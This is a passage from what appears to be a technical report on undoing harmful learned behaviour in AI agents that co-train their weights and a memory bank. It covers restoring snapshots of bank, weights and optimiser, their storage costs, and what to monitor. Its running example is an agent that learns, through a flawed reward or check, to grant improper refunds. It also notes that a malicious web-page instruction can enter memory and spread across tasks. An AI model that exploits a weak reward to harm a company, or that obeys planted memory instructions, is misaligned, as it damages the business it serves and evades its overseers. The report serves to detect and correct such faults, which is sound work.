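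ChronoMem doesn't restore weights. To undo a harmful edit in a co-trained system, the developer needs matching snapshots of the memory bank, the weights and the optimiser, which is the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes. If the developer restores only some of these, what the agent learned from the edit can return through the others.

| What the developer restores | How the lesson can return |
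|---|---|
| Bank only | The policy still gives refunds, and the writer infers the lesson again from new attempts |
| Weights and optimiser only | The entry prompts new refunds, which training reinforces |
| Bank and weights only | The optimiser still pushes the weights towards refunds |

The last effect is temporary but can be large. Adam, the optimiser used for MemHarness, keeps a running average of past gradients and usually retains 90% of it at each step. If the new gradients were all zero, the old average would push at 0.9 of its strength on the next step, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of nine full steps. (This leaves out a second average, which scales the step size.)

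If the writer and retriever also learn, their weights and any usefulness scores should be saved in the same snapshot as the memory. When models update on separate schedules, as in Complementary RL, training has to pause while the system saves them together. After a rollback, the developer should discard unfinished attempts that started with the bad entry in memory. The developer also has to change the reward or check that let the entry through, or the agent will probably learn the same lesson again.

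Full snapshots are large. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the weights need about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Adam's two averages need another 56 at four bytes per value. A practical compromise is to save the bank at every write and take a full snapshot at intervals. If the lesson entered at step 1,240, the developer found it at step 1,800, and full snapshots exist for every 500 steps, training has to return to step 1,000, losing 800 steps of work. None of these studies tests such a rollback, and a rollback can't recover refunds the company has already paid.

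### What to monitor

A developer who notices a bad entry early has less to undo. The following set of safeguards is this report's own synthesis. Separate studies support parts of it, but none tests the whole set on a co-trained agent.

| What to measure at each snapshot | What the refund lesson might cause | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with and without memory | Higher ratings with memory, along with more improper refunds | Harm that no outcome measure records |
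| A fixed set of old tasks | Worse explanations of company policy | Loss of skills outside the set |
| Safety tests, with and without memory | Refunds for customers who only asked a question | Kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test |
| Size of the bank and number of edits | Many near-copies of the same advice | One short, harmful entry |
| Origin of the most influential entries | Most refund advice traces back to a few early episodes | Influence that has moved into the weights |

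Running the safety tests with and without the memory bank also helps to locate the fault. If improper refunds stop when the developer removes the bank, correcting the bank may be enough. If they continue, the habit is probably in the model's weights, and the developer needs a full rollback or further training. The tests should use the same cases each time, and enough of them that one changed response has little effect on the result.

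Retrieval counts are a reasonable first guide to influence, but an agent may retrieve an entry often and ignore it. Removing the most-used entries one at a time gives a better estimate but takes more test runs. For each influential entry, the log should show the episodes it came from, the version of the policy that produced them, every later edit, and any outside text that contributed to it. Outside text matters because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in agents, explains, an attack on one task can affect many later ones once a malicious instruction from a web page enters memory.
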